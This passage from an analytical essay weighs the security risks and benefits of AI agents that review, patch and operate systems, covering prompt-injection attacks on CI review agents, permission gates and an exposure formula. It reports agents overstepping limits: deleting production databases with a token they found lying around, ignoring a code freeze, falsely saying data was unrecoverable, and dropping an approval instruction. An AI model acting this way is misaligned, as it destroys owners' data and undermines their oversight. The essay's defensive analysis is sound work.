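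Some precautions appear to remove untrusted input but still let the agent read it. Many of the vulnerable workflows asked the model to ignore prompt injection, which relies on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only a bug report's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the report's text out of the owner's instructions, but the agent still reads it. In Aikido's tests, attacks on Claude workflows open to everyone almost always worked even when the agent fetched the text itself.

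Agents can do more useful work if one reads and another writes. The reading agent handles strangers' text but has no credentials, while the writing agent has credentials but never sees that text. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests a version in which one session plans some research, another searches the web, and a third changes the code, with a person reading the notes passed between them. The extra sessions and the reading take time, but each session can have fewer permissions.

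The owner has to restrict what the reading agent can pass to the second agent, or the attacker's instructions can get through too. In 419 of the 496 exploitable workflows, the model's output carried the attacker's influence into a later script. A reading agent that must choose one of eight labels can mislead the next step in at most seven ways, all of which the owner can consider in advance, while one that returns a one-page summary can pass on almost anything. The two agents also must not share a cache, disk or credentials, because sharing any of these would undo the separation.

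Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce what an attacker gains, but they don't prevent an agent from following the attacker's instructions. The easiest measure in the table is a single setting that keeps GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code from leaving a credential on the machine's disk. The setting stopped three of the nine attacks without affecting any ordinary review, but it could not protect credentials stored elsewhere, such as the key that one agent used to reach its model.

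Expiry dates help because people often fail to cancel credentials. One of Cline's credentials still worked eight days after the company thought it had replaced them all, and attackers still had access 18 days after Aqua's incomplete replacement. A credential that expires after an hour stops working even if nobody deletes it. Cline now issues a temporary credential for each release. An attacker who controls the release process while that credential is valid can still publish a bad release, so its permissions matter as much as its lifetime. Cline's credential for nightly test versions, for instance, could also publish the version meant for all users.

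Human approval is the weakest of these limits, although it can stop any attack that the person recognises. Isbarov and colleagues note that a maintainer can prevent the attack by refusing to start the agent on a suspicious change, but agreeing to start it restores the original danger. Approval after the agent's work has a similar weakness. When the agent could only advise, all nine attacks still achieved their immediate aim. The agent could no longer merge a bad change, but a person relying on its review might have done so.

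The person approving an action also has to see what it will do. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes coding agents that could run certain file commands without asking the user. It also reports that invisible characters in text sometimes hid the commands. Even a visible request to install a package gives the person little information about what the package will do. Approval works best for rare actions with clear consequences, such as publishing a release, because people who get many requests may approve them without reading them, as they may with patches.

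Two attacks still worked against the combined file, tool and credential limits. One used the description of the change to persuade the reviewer. The other ran up the owner's bill by making the agent do unnecessary work, though a spending limit would cap that cost. Reviewing changes only from trusted authors stopped both attacks, but the agent then completed only three of the five ordinary reviews. An owner might reasonably accept an occasional inflated bill so that the agent can keep reviewing outsiders' work, but still not let it approve that work alone.

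Owners should also ask how a seller measured an agent's resistance to attacks. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live tests with three simulators that researchers use to measure it. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best simulator missed ten and the other two missed all of them, because none of the simulators reproduced where GitHub stores its credentials. Testing the agent on a temporary copy of the owner's setup, with worthless credentials, is more informative than a general score.

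### Whether a confined agent adds much risk

Supporters of agents can reply that the agents in these cases were poorly confined, and that a properly confined agent adds little to *a*, the incidents that an agent causes or that attackers cause through it. Isolation apparently protected Aqua's commercial products from a serious attack, which supports this reply. The measurements also support it, since a few restrictions reduced successful attacks from nine to two while the agent still completed four of five ordinary reviews.

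It is hard to tell whether an agent is properly confined. Cline's agent worked on a temporary machine and could not change the project's code, and Google's had only four commands. Both would have looked reasonably safe to someone reading the list of permissions, but in each case the danger came from something nearby, a shared cache or a set of credentials. An owner therefore has to examine the whole machine and everything it shares with other systems, which takes more skill than filling in the agent's settings.

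Attacks through a proposing agent are manageable because it can work on an isolated copy of the code, without credentials, and hand a patch to a person. Someone who takes control of the agent can write a bad patch, hide a flaw or waste money, but cannot publish anything. If the reviewer treats the patch like one from an unknown contributor, *a* should be small. The owner still has to install updates to the agent carefully, since a malicious version could attack the machine it runs on.

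Limiting access is a much weaker defense for an operating agent, because the access that makes it useful is also what an attacker wants. OpenClaw's users connect it to their private accounts because it can do little for them otherwise. If an owner restricts a server agent to restarting one service when a particular error appears, the risk is low, but an ordinary script could do the same job.

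## Limiting the damage an agent can do by itself

An agent with access to a running system can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) classifies 199 incidents involving agents, 72 of which happened in real use. No attacker took part in 62 of those incidents, and only two of the 72 were prompt injection. Among 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, 76 were prompt injection. The difference between real use and demonstrations is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because owners notice a deleted database at once but may never discover stolen data. Still, guarding agents only against attackers would not have prevented most of the harm reported so far. In 2026 some AI developers also disclosed that their own agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation.

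### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the company's database on 24 April 2026.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage.

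The agent then sent a single command that deleted the volume within nine seconds. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, did not require confirmation. The volume held both the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. The newest other copy was three months old. When people arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

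Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover any of the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had restored all of it. He added that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, whatever backups a customer sets up. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API.

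The model tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume, used a token that nobody had given it for the job, and guessed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. These errors destroyed a business's records because the token was in a readable file and worked across the whole account, the API had no way to undo the deletion, and the customer's backups were stored with the original data.

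Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also had tokens limited to one project or environment, but admitted that its design made it easy to create the broadest kind. A narrower token might not have saved the database. If Crane needed the token for the live service's domains, it had to work in production, and the project tokens Abdelwahab describes don't restrict which commands can be run there.

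Crane relied heavily on a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for its reasons generates a plausible explanation afterwards rather than consulting a record. The confession does show that PocketOS was relying on written rules for protection. The quoted rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, though a careful engineer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered it too. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limit.

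### Replit, Amazon and a course website

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software company Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes to the project. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand.

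The model violated the freeze and was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. But the agent, which was meant for development, could also write to the production database, and the freeze evidently did not block its commands. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate the development and production databases and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Both changes work even if the model does not follow its instructions again.

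Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about an AWS outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. In that account, engineers let AWS's agent Kiro change a system, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, and the change didn't need approval from a second person, which AWS normally requires.

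Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave someone more access than intended. It says that any tool or manual action could have caused the same failure, and that the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region. Amazon also made a second person's review mandatory for access to production. Both sides therefore agree that the access was excessive. Amazon's phrase "user error" doesn't cover the decision to delete a whole environment, which was a poor way to make the change. An engineer with that role could have done the same, but neither side offers evidence on whether one would have. The newspaper also reported a second outage, but Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS.

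Alexey Grigorev, who runs a website for data courses, made the first mistakes before Claude Code, an AI agent, deleted the site's infrastructure. He wanted to move a new site onto the infrastructure that the course site already used. Claude advised against sharing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Grigorev went ahead. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on his new laptop, which made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to remove. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, to erase the course site's network, services, database and recovery snapshots.

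Grigorev later recovered the database, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. The agent had acted on a wrong assumption about the system without checking it. The mistake was serious because a single Terraform setup controlled both sites and their snapshots. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev took responsibility and argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

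### Why a small error spreads

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that minor faults can lead to disasters in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with no spare time and no substitute if something fails.

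The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, which means people can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, four failures coincided, though the staff could easily have handled any one of them. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

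Perrow's theory predicts that an agent with wide access will make it more likely that several faults, each harmless alone, combine into an accident before anyone understands what is happening. The agent can connect parts of a system that nobody meant to connect, and it acts within seconds.

PocketOS fits this description quite well, because the agent connected a mismatched credential, a stray token, a missing confirmation and badly placed backups, none of which had caused a disaster separately. But by Perrow's own standard, these cases are mostly ordinary, preventable failures. He reserved the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he did not count even Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Storing backups with the original, giving a domain tool the power to delete data and giving an AWS role too much power are all familiar mistakes with known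 remedies.

The evidence for tight coupling is better. At Railway, deleting the same volume through the website would have been reversible for 48 hours, and that slack was the only difference between the two deletions. An owner can usually add this kind of slack without redesigning the whole system, whereas removing unplanned interactions from an existing system takes much longer.

Proponents of a rival theory, High Reliability Theory, put more faith in training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level of an organisation. Amazon's practice of reviewing each incident and adding safeguards fits this approach. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. He also argued that backup systems and safety devices can do more harm than good. At Three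 Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. An owner who surrounds an agent with filters, monitors and more agents may therefore be adding to the risk.

Perrow also criticised accident investigations, and the criticism applies to everything above. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Many companies have probably lost nothing despite running agents that can reach tokens with excessive permissions. Until someone counts those companies, we can use these cases to understand how such accidents happen, but not to estimate how often they do.

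### Why a supervisor may be unable to step in

A person watching an agent may not be able to stop it in time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this kind of oversight often fails in factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over in an emergency. But skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may be inexperienced by the time something breaks. Emergencies also tend to require more skill than normal operation.

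A supervisor needs to know the system's current state as well as how it works in general. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its state. A supervisor called in suddenly by an alarm has no time to do this. People also can't watch effectively for rare faults, because even a motivated person's attention fails after about half an hour when little happens. Bainbridge added that if a computer got the job because it decides better and faster than people, checking its decisions as it makes them is an impossible task for a person.

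For agents, this predicts that people will approve actions without much thought, lose the ability to do the work themselves, and react too late. The last prediction is clearly right for fast errors, since nobody can notice, understand and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised having a reliable automatic response, and not building the process at all if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

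There is some evidence that developers approve agents' actions without thinking. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials with access to production databases. Two of the agents then deleted production tables. This did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but none of the controls would have distinguished them from important ones.

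People who check an agent's commands may still not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files and found that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a command would do to the files. Deletion was involved in 39% of the reports. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent.

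*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared code reviews of changes made by agents and by people in the same projects. Among changes with a recorded review, a person took part in reviewing about 42% of the agents' changes and 47% of the people's. Human oversight looks limited in both groups, and only slightly more so for agents. The true shares may be higher, because some reviewers read a change without leaving a comment.

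The cases do not yet show a loss of skill. Lemkin recovered his database after his agent said recovery was impossible, and Grigorev teaches Terraform. Both relied too much on an agent but could still do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned about the next generation of operators, who never learned to run the process by hand, and agents have not been in use long enough to test that warning.

### Whether people make fewer mistakes

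People also delete databases and misconfigure servers, and engineers caused outages long before agents existed. When Amazon reviewed several outages of its shopping site in March 2026, it said only one involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has a stake in this count, however, and Fortune (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Manual work is also slow, and a server that waits weeks for a person to patch it is exposed all that time.

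The few direct comparisons of error rates concern code, and they do not generally show agents making more errors. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which may stop other code from working, in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by people. The agents' advantage does not extend to maintenance, the kind of work closest to patching servers. The agents and people may also have had different tasks.

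*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers undid changes by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than changes by people, while results for other agents varied. When a person later fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from an agent less often than chance would predict, with a ratio of 0.33 for Claude Code. This measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves and bugs nobody has found, so it may understate how many bugs agents introduce.

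None of these studies counts errors on live servers, where a mistake takes effect immediately. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published rates. A useful comparison would give people and agents the same jobs and permissions, then count harmful errors per thousand changes. An owner would also need to know how many changes each makes, because agents work faster. An agent with half a person's error rate that makes five times as many changes will cause two and a half times as many errors in a year.

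### A permission plan for patching servers

Suppose an agent patches 500 servers, 20 of which hold databases. The agent should have no administrator login and no command line. Instead, it should send requests to a gate, a small program with no language model that holds the credentials and accepts only a few kinds of command. The gate should be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, because it is a safety device that can itself fail.

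| Action | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person's approval | How to undo it | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read package versions, service status and error codes | Any server | Nothing | Not needed | None |
| Install an update | Ordinary servers, in stages, if health checks pass | Database servers; urgent releases that no independent source confirms | Reinstall the old version from the owner's own store | About four hours for the fleet, plus any wait for approval |
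| Restart a server | One batch at a time, after moving its traffic | Database servers | Start the previous kernel | Perhaps ten minutes a batch |
| Switch off a feature | Features on a list agreed in advance | Anything else | Switch it on again | None, or the wait for approval |
| Remove a package | Only request it | Every removal | Restore it within 48 hours | Two days before the removal is final |
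| Change customer data, backups, accounts, credentials, firewall rules, logs or the gate; create servers | Never | A person does this without the agent | Depends on the change | A person's time |

The ban on creating servers is meant to prevent unnecessary spending. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 48 failures in which coding agents caused direct financial loss, for example by starting expensive cloud machines. An agent that installs updates doesn't need to create servers.

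Approval must be recorded in the gate, because an agent can lose an instruction to wait for it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed the agent had dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised a long conversation. In another case, a subagent got a folder's path wrong and erased the user's home directory. The gate should therefore show the approver the exact servers and packages a request would affect, rather than the agent's description of them.

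Some updates are hard to undo. A new database version may rewrite its files in a format the old version cannot read, so reinstalling the old program is not enough. For the 20 database servers, the gate should back up the data before each update and stop if the backup fails. If a server doesn't start after a kernel update, someone needs a separate console to select the old kernel. Undoing an update also reopens the vulnerability it fixed, so the owner should switch off the affected feature or block access to it until a better patch arrives.

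Backups belong in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the gate holds. The backup system should fetch data from the servers, so that no server needs permission to write to the backup store, and it should refuse to delete any copy for 30 days. With nightly backups, the owner can still lose up to a day's data. Hourly backups reduce that to an hour but cost more. Only the copies made before database updates slow the patching. Somebody should restore a backup every month, because an untested one may not work.

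The gate should log every request, including refused ones, in a store that the agent cannot change. Each entry should record the time, the servers, the exact package, the approver and the result. Logging adds negligible delay. The owner should also keep the text the agent read and the model version, so that investigators do not have to rely on the agent's explanation. Several refused requests in a row should raise an alarm and suspend the agent. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm has stopped working. To catch such a failure, the owner can send one forbidden request each day and check that the alarm goes off.

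The main drawback of requiring approval is the delay. At the 0.2% daily risk of a break-in used earlier for a dangerous known flaw, an update that waits 14 hours overnight for approval adds about 0.12 percentage points to that risk. The wait is worthwhile only if approval prevents a failure as bad as a break-in at least once in about 860 such updates. If an engineer on call answers within half an hour, the added risk falls to about 0.004 percentage points, and approval needs to prevent only one such failure in 24,000 updates. Reviewing 100 requests a day at two minutes each would take more than three hours, but this plan should produce only a few requests a week.

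The agent can still do harm within these limits. A faulty update that passes the health checks will reach every ordinary server in about four hours, so every engineer on call should be able to suspend the gate immediately. Once a month, an engineer should also patch one batch without the agent, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift. This takes a few hours and keeps someone practiced enough to finish the job by hand when the agent has to stop.

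## Estimating the net effect on a given system

An owner who has limited what an agent can do still has to decide whether it makes the system safer overall. The owner can do this by estimating the inputs to the exposure formula, R = n × h × w + a. The inputs in the examples below are invented and would need to be replaced with the owner's own estimates.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 relevant vulnerabilities arise in a system each year (n). On any one day, attackers have a 0.005% chance of exploiting each unfixed one (h = 0.00005), and people take 30 days on average to fix it (w). Without an agent, R = 40 × 0.00005 × 30 = 0.06 incidents a year, or about one every 17 years.

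An agent fixes vulnerabilities in three days, but some of its patches fail. The owner marks the failed ones as done, and those vulnerabilities stay open for 120 days in all, until somebody notices. If f is the share of patches that fail in this way, the mean window is

w = 3 × (1 − f) + 120 × f = 3 + 117f

If a third of the patches fail, w is 42 days and R is 0.084, so the system is worse off than before, even if the agent never causes an incident itself (a = 0). If 5% fail, w is 8.85 days and R is about 0.018. Adding a = 0.02, or one incident in 50 years caused by or through the agent, brings the total to about 0.038, which is still below the original 0.06.

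The agent breaks even when R with the agent equals 0.06. With a = 0, this happens at w = 30, so 3 + 117f = 30 and the break-even failure rate f is about 23%. With a = 0.02, the vulnerabilities can contribute only 0.04, so the break-even w falls to 20 and f to about 15%. If a is above 0.054, the agent does net harm even if every patch works.

The owner could instead remove components that account for a quarter of the vulnerabilities. That lowers R to 0.045 without any agent.

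| Course | n | w (days) | a | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Agent, a third of patches fail | 40 | 42 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Agent, 5% fail | 40 | 8.85 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Agent, 5% fail, with incidents of its own | 40 | 8.85 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| Remove components, no agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Remove components and use the agent | 30 | 8.85 | 0.02 | 0.033 |

Removing components and adding the agent gives the best result of the realistic options, but the agent contributes less once the components are gone. It prevents 0.012 incidents a year instead of 0.022, and the break-even failure rate falls from 15% to about 12%, because *a* does not shrink with *n*. An owner who plans to do both should therefore remove components first and then reassess whether the agent is worth adding.

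The 30 days must also account for people's failed patches. If people fixed 95% of flaws in 30 days but their failed patches left the other 5% open for 120 days, w without an agent would be 34.5 days. The break-even rate with a = 0 would then rise to about 27%.

### Which inputs matter most

When 5% of patches fail, the failed patches account for 6 of the 8.85 days in w. Finding them sooner helps much more than making the agent faster, since fixing flaws in one day instead of three saves only 1.9 days. If retesting exposes failed patches after 60 days instead of 120, w falls to 22 days and R to 0.044 even for the agent that fails a third of the time. Help Net Security quotes Le and colleagues as calling a patch that hides an open flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all". That is true in the example because people would otherwise have fixed the flaw on day 30.

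Whether f or a matters more depends on h. If h is ten times lower, the exposure without an agent is 0.006, so an agent with a = 0.02 can't be worthwhile however good its patches are. If h is ten times higher, the exposure without an agent is 0.6, the value of a hardly matters, and the break-even failure rate is about 22%. As attackers get better tools, the case for an agent becomes stronger on systems they can easily reach.

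Using one average h also hides the easiest improvement, which is to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities first. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that CISA's risk-based deadlines let some repairs wait until a system's next major upgrade. Suppose two of the 40 vulnerabilities carry 90% of the danger. If people fix those two in three days and the rest in 30, R falls to 0.0018 × 3 + 0.0002 × 30 = 0.011, which is lower than any result in the table. People can do this without an agent if they recognise the two in time.

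The agent may also fail on the flaws that matter most. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that teams make the easy repairs first, so the flaws they leave unfixed are not a random sample. A badly drawn boundary between two services, for example, is hard to fix and often valuable to an attacker. He concedes exceptions, such as memory errors in code that reads outsiders' files, which are usually easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. If the two flaws in 40 whose patches fail are twice as dangerous as the others, R for the agent with a = 0 rises from 0.018 to 0.030.

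An agent that also writes new features can raise n. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that agent-written code introduced more vulnerabilities. In the example with 5% failures and a = 0.02, n would have to rise from 40 to about 90 before the agent did net harm. A smaller increase could cancel the benefit if the owner's expected benefit is small.

### Why a benchmark failure rate does not fit

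Researchers have measured failure rates from about a fifth to more than half. Using these rates as f would give values of R from 0.053 to 0.13, so the owner's decision would depend on which study they used.

A benchmark counts every wrong patch, whereas f counts only the wrong patches that someone accepts. Suppose a third of the agent's patches are wrong, checks catch 85% of those, and people fix the flaws behind the rejected patches in the usual 30 days. About 67% of flaws then stay open for three days, 28% for 30 days and 5% for 120 days. That makes w 16.5 days and R 0.033, so the agent that previously increased the system's exposure now nearly halves it. With a = 0.02, the total is 0.053, which is only slightly lower than with no agent.

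Test conditions also differ from the owner's. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper behind 1Password's figures, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet conclude that highly automated pipelines are more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide them than to fix them. That may be right for the six complex flaws they chose. But they also recommend tight constraints and supervision by engineers who know the code, and an owner who follows that advice should see a different f.

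A benchmark rate is least useful when the agent installs vendors' patches instead of writing its own. The vendor has already fixed the flaw, so the agent can't misunderstand its cause, but it can choose the wrong version, miss a server or forget a restart. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, warns that a closed ticket does not prove that machines received the fix. Something similar happened when Alpine upgraded its GitLab server but remained vulnerable.

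The 2.46% rate at which agents chose package versions with a known vulnerability isn't a good estimate of f either. It would give an R of only about 0.012, but many of those changes added new packages instead of fixing anything, and the rate doesn't count missed servers and restarts. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safe version was available in 87% of the vulnerable cases, so an owner who checks versions automatically should see a lower rate.

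The owner's patches are a better source. If an expert re-examines 20 randomly chosen patches that the owner accepted and finds no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 14%, just under the 15% break-even rate. A higher rate than 14% would produce 20 good patches in a row less than 5% of the time. If the expert finds one failure, the sample has to grow to 31 patches, with no further failures, to support the same conclusion.

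### The three placements compared

A proposing agent shortens only the time it takes to write a patch. Suppose writing takes five of the 30 days, and review, release and installation take the other 25. If the agent wrote perfect patches instantly, R would fall from 0.06 to 0.05. This gain is so small that it disappears once about 5% of the patches that pass review are wrong. But a is close to zero, so trying such an agent is not very risky.

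An agent that merges changes can reduce *w* the most, as in the worked example. If it installs other people's releases, *a* must include incidents from malicious ones. In the earlier example of 500 releases a year, malicious releases add about 0.01 incidents with a cooldown and about 0.05 without one, which is nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

A co-founder of the security company Mondoo writes in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that many teams limit agents to recommendations or low-risk systems, or add so much manual review that the speed advantage disappears. These teams pay for an agent that can merge fixes but get about the same w as with one that only proposes them.

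An operating agent should be compared with a scheduled updater, which can also restart servers. If the updater brings w down to five days, R is 0.01 incidents a year. Replacing the updater with an agent that takes three days and never fails lowers R by only 0.004, so the agent would have to cause less than one incident in 250 years to be worth using. An agent is more likely to help where the updater often gets stuck and nobody is available to fix it.

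### Three kinds of owner

Volunteer projects have little time for review, and false reports use up part of it. *The AI Asymmetry* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises a Moody's study according to which such reports have led some companies to scale back their rewards for finding bugs. If false reports raise a project's w from 30 to 40 days, R rises from 0.06 to 0.08, even without any bad patches. Agents are safest here when the maintainer starts them herself, for example to reproduce a report or write a test. Removing old features may help more, because it also leaves her with less code to maintain.

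A firm with a security team is the best candidate for a merging agent because it can catch failed patches and undo bad updates, but its gains may be modest. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025), which compares organisations before and after they changed their controls, reports improvements of only 4% to 9% in finance, probably because those firms were already well protected.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that some organisations fix flaws they expect attackers to use before CISA adds them to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. In 2025 defenders did this for 63.7 million instances (one flaw on one machine), 30% more than the year before. But their share of all such instances fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, because the total grew faster. These organisations are more likely to lack capacity than skill, so an agent that handles routine updates could free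 people to work on the dangerous flaws.

Suppose a device maker seldom sends out updates, and its product has ten vulnerabilities a year that stay open for 400 days each, which gives an R of 0.2 for each device. If an agent writes patches in three days instead of 30, w falls only to 373 days and R to 0.187. Removing half of the vulnerable components lowers R to 0.1. The maker would therefore gain more from using agents before the product ships, when a fix doesn't depend on customers installing anything, and from adding automatic updates.

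Makers do not yet face much legal pressure to fix flaws. Sistany notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours since 11 September 2026, but does not require them to fix flaws until December 2027. If a maker's agent finds a flaw and the maker postpones the repair, the Act requires no report until someone exploits the flaw.

### Evidence on breaches

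No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether automated remediation increases or reduces breaches. Such a study would be difficult because incidents are rare. To distinguish 0.038 incidents a year from 0.06 with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to observe about 1,500 systems with an agent and 1,500 without for a year, so no single owner will see the difference in their own incident record.

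The closest recent study, *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), measures delays. It found 469 GitHub security advisories with signs that a coding agent had worked on the fix or in the project. GitHub took a mean of 22.0 days to review them, compared with 19.5 days for other advisories from the same months, but the difference could be due to chance. The study did not examine whether the patches were correct or whether anyone was attacked.

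In the same data, the typical review delay for advisories that started on GitHub rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 in September. Dependabot relies on reviewed advisories for its alerts, so an agent that waits for an alert and then acts within three days could leave a flaw open for more than six weeks. Owners comparing an agent with people should measure both response times from when the flaw becomes public.

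Older research supports the assumption that a shorter window helps. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) used 350 attack campaigns by skilled groups between 2008 and 2020 to calculate how well different update habits would have protected five common Windows products. Waiting a month made the odds of a compromise 4.9 times as high as updating immediately, and waiting three months made them 9.1 times as high. Even a company that always updated immediately would have been compromised in 14% to 33% of attacks. With realistic delays for testing, a company could skip 88% of updates and install only those that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities without significantly changing its odds of a compromise. This also supports choosing the right updates over installing more of them.

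Patching also affects only some incidents, and an agent that patches perfectly would do little to stop attacks that use stolen passwords. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) judged patching an effective control in 19 of 45 documented cases.

Annual breach reports can't yet show the net effect of agents on security. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers now get in through vulnerabilities more often than through stolen credentials, but it covers incidents only up to October 2025, before most of the agents discussed here were in use. Insurers could provide better evidence. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links organisations' security practices to their insurance claims, and an earlier Marsh McLennan study did this by matching claims with questionnaires about controls. Adding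 a question about agents to such questionnaires would be easy, though early adopters probably differ from other firms in many other ways.

### Why counts of patches and CVEs mislead

Abbasi's data show that exposure can rise even when defenders fix more vulnerabilities. Between 2024 and 2025, instances of vulnerabilities on the KEV list grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Defenders therefore closed about 343 million instances within 28 days, up from 216 million, but the number still open at that point rose from about 80 million to 184 million.

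The median time to close a flaw stayed at nine days throughout. That number covers only the flaws people closed, so it can stay low while many others remain open. If an agent fixes nine flaws in three days each and never fixes the tenth, its average time to fix is three days. Counting the tenth flaw's first year raises the average to 39 days. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells vulnerability management and wants customers to automate repairs. His figures show that existing methods fall behind, but they don't show that automation reduces breaches.

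CVE counts mostly reflect how hard people are looking for vulnerabilities. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. Staff at the US vulnerability database processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The number of changes an agent makes is no better a measure of exposure. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' proposed changes that drew no discussion did not change the net number of vulnerabilities in the project.

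Sistany prefers to measure coverage, the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number identified. An owner can improve that ratio by looking for fewer flaws, so Sistany wants organisations to publish the scope of their scans alongside it. He sensibly doesn't count workarounds as fixes, but a workaround such as switching off a vulnerable feature does reduce exposure, so an owner should record it separately.

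### What to measure before and after

An owner should start measuring at least a few months before the agent starts work. Five measures cover most of the formula:

- The time from a flaw's disclosure until a test confirms the fix on every affected machine. Report the share still open after 7, 28 and 90 days, so that unfixed flaws count. Keep emergency fixes separate from routine ones, as Omelchenko advises, because a single average can hide a slow routine process.
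- The share of vulnerabilities that someone has to reopen because the patch failed, and how long each had been marked as fixed. Re-examine the same share of people's patches, or the agent will look worse only because people are watching it more closely.
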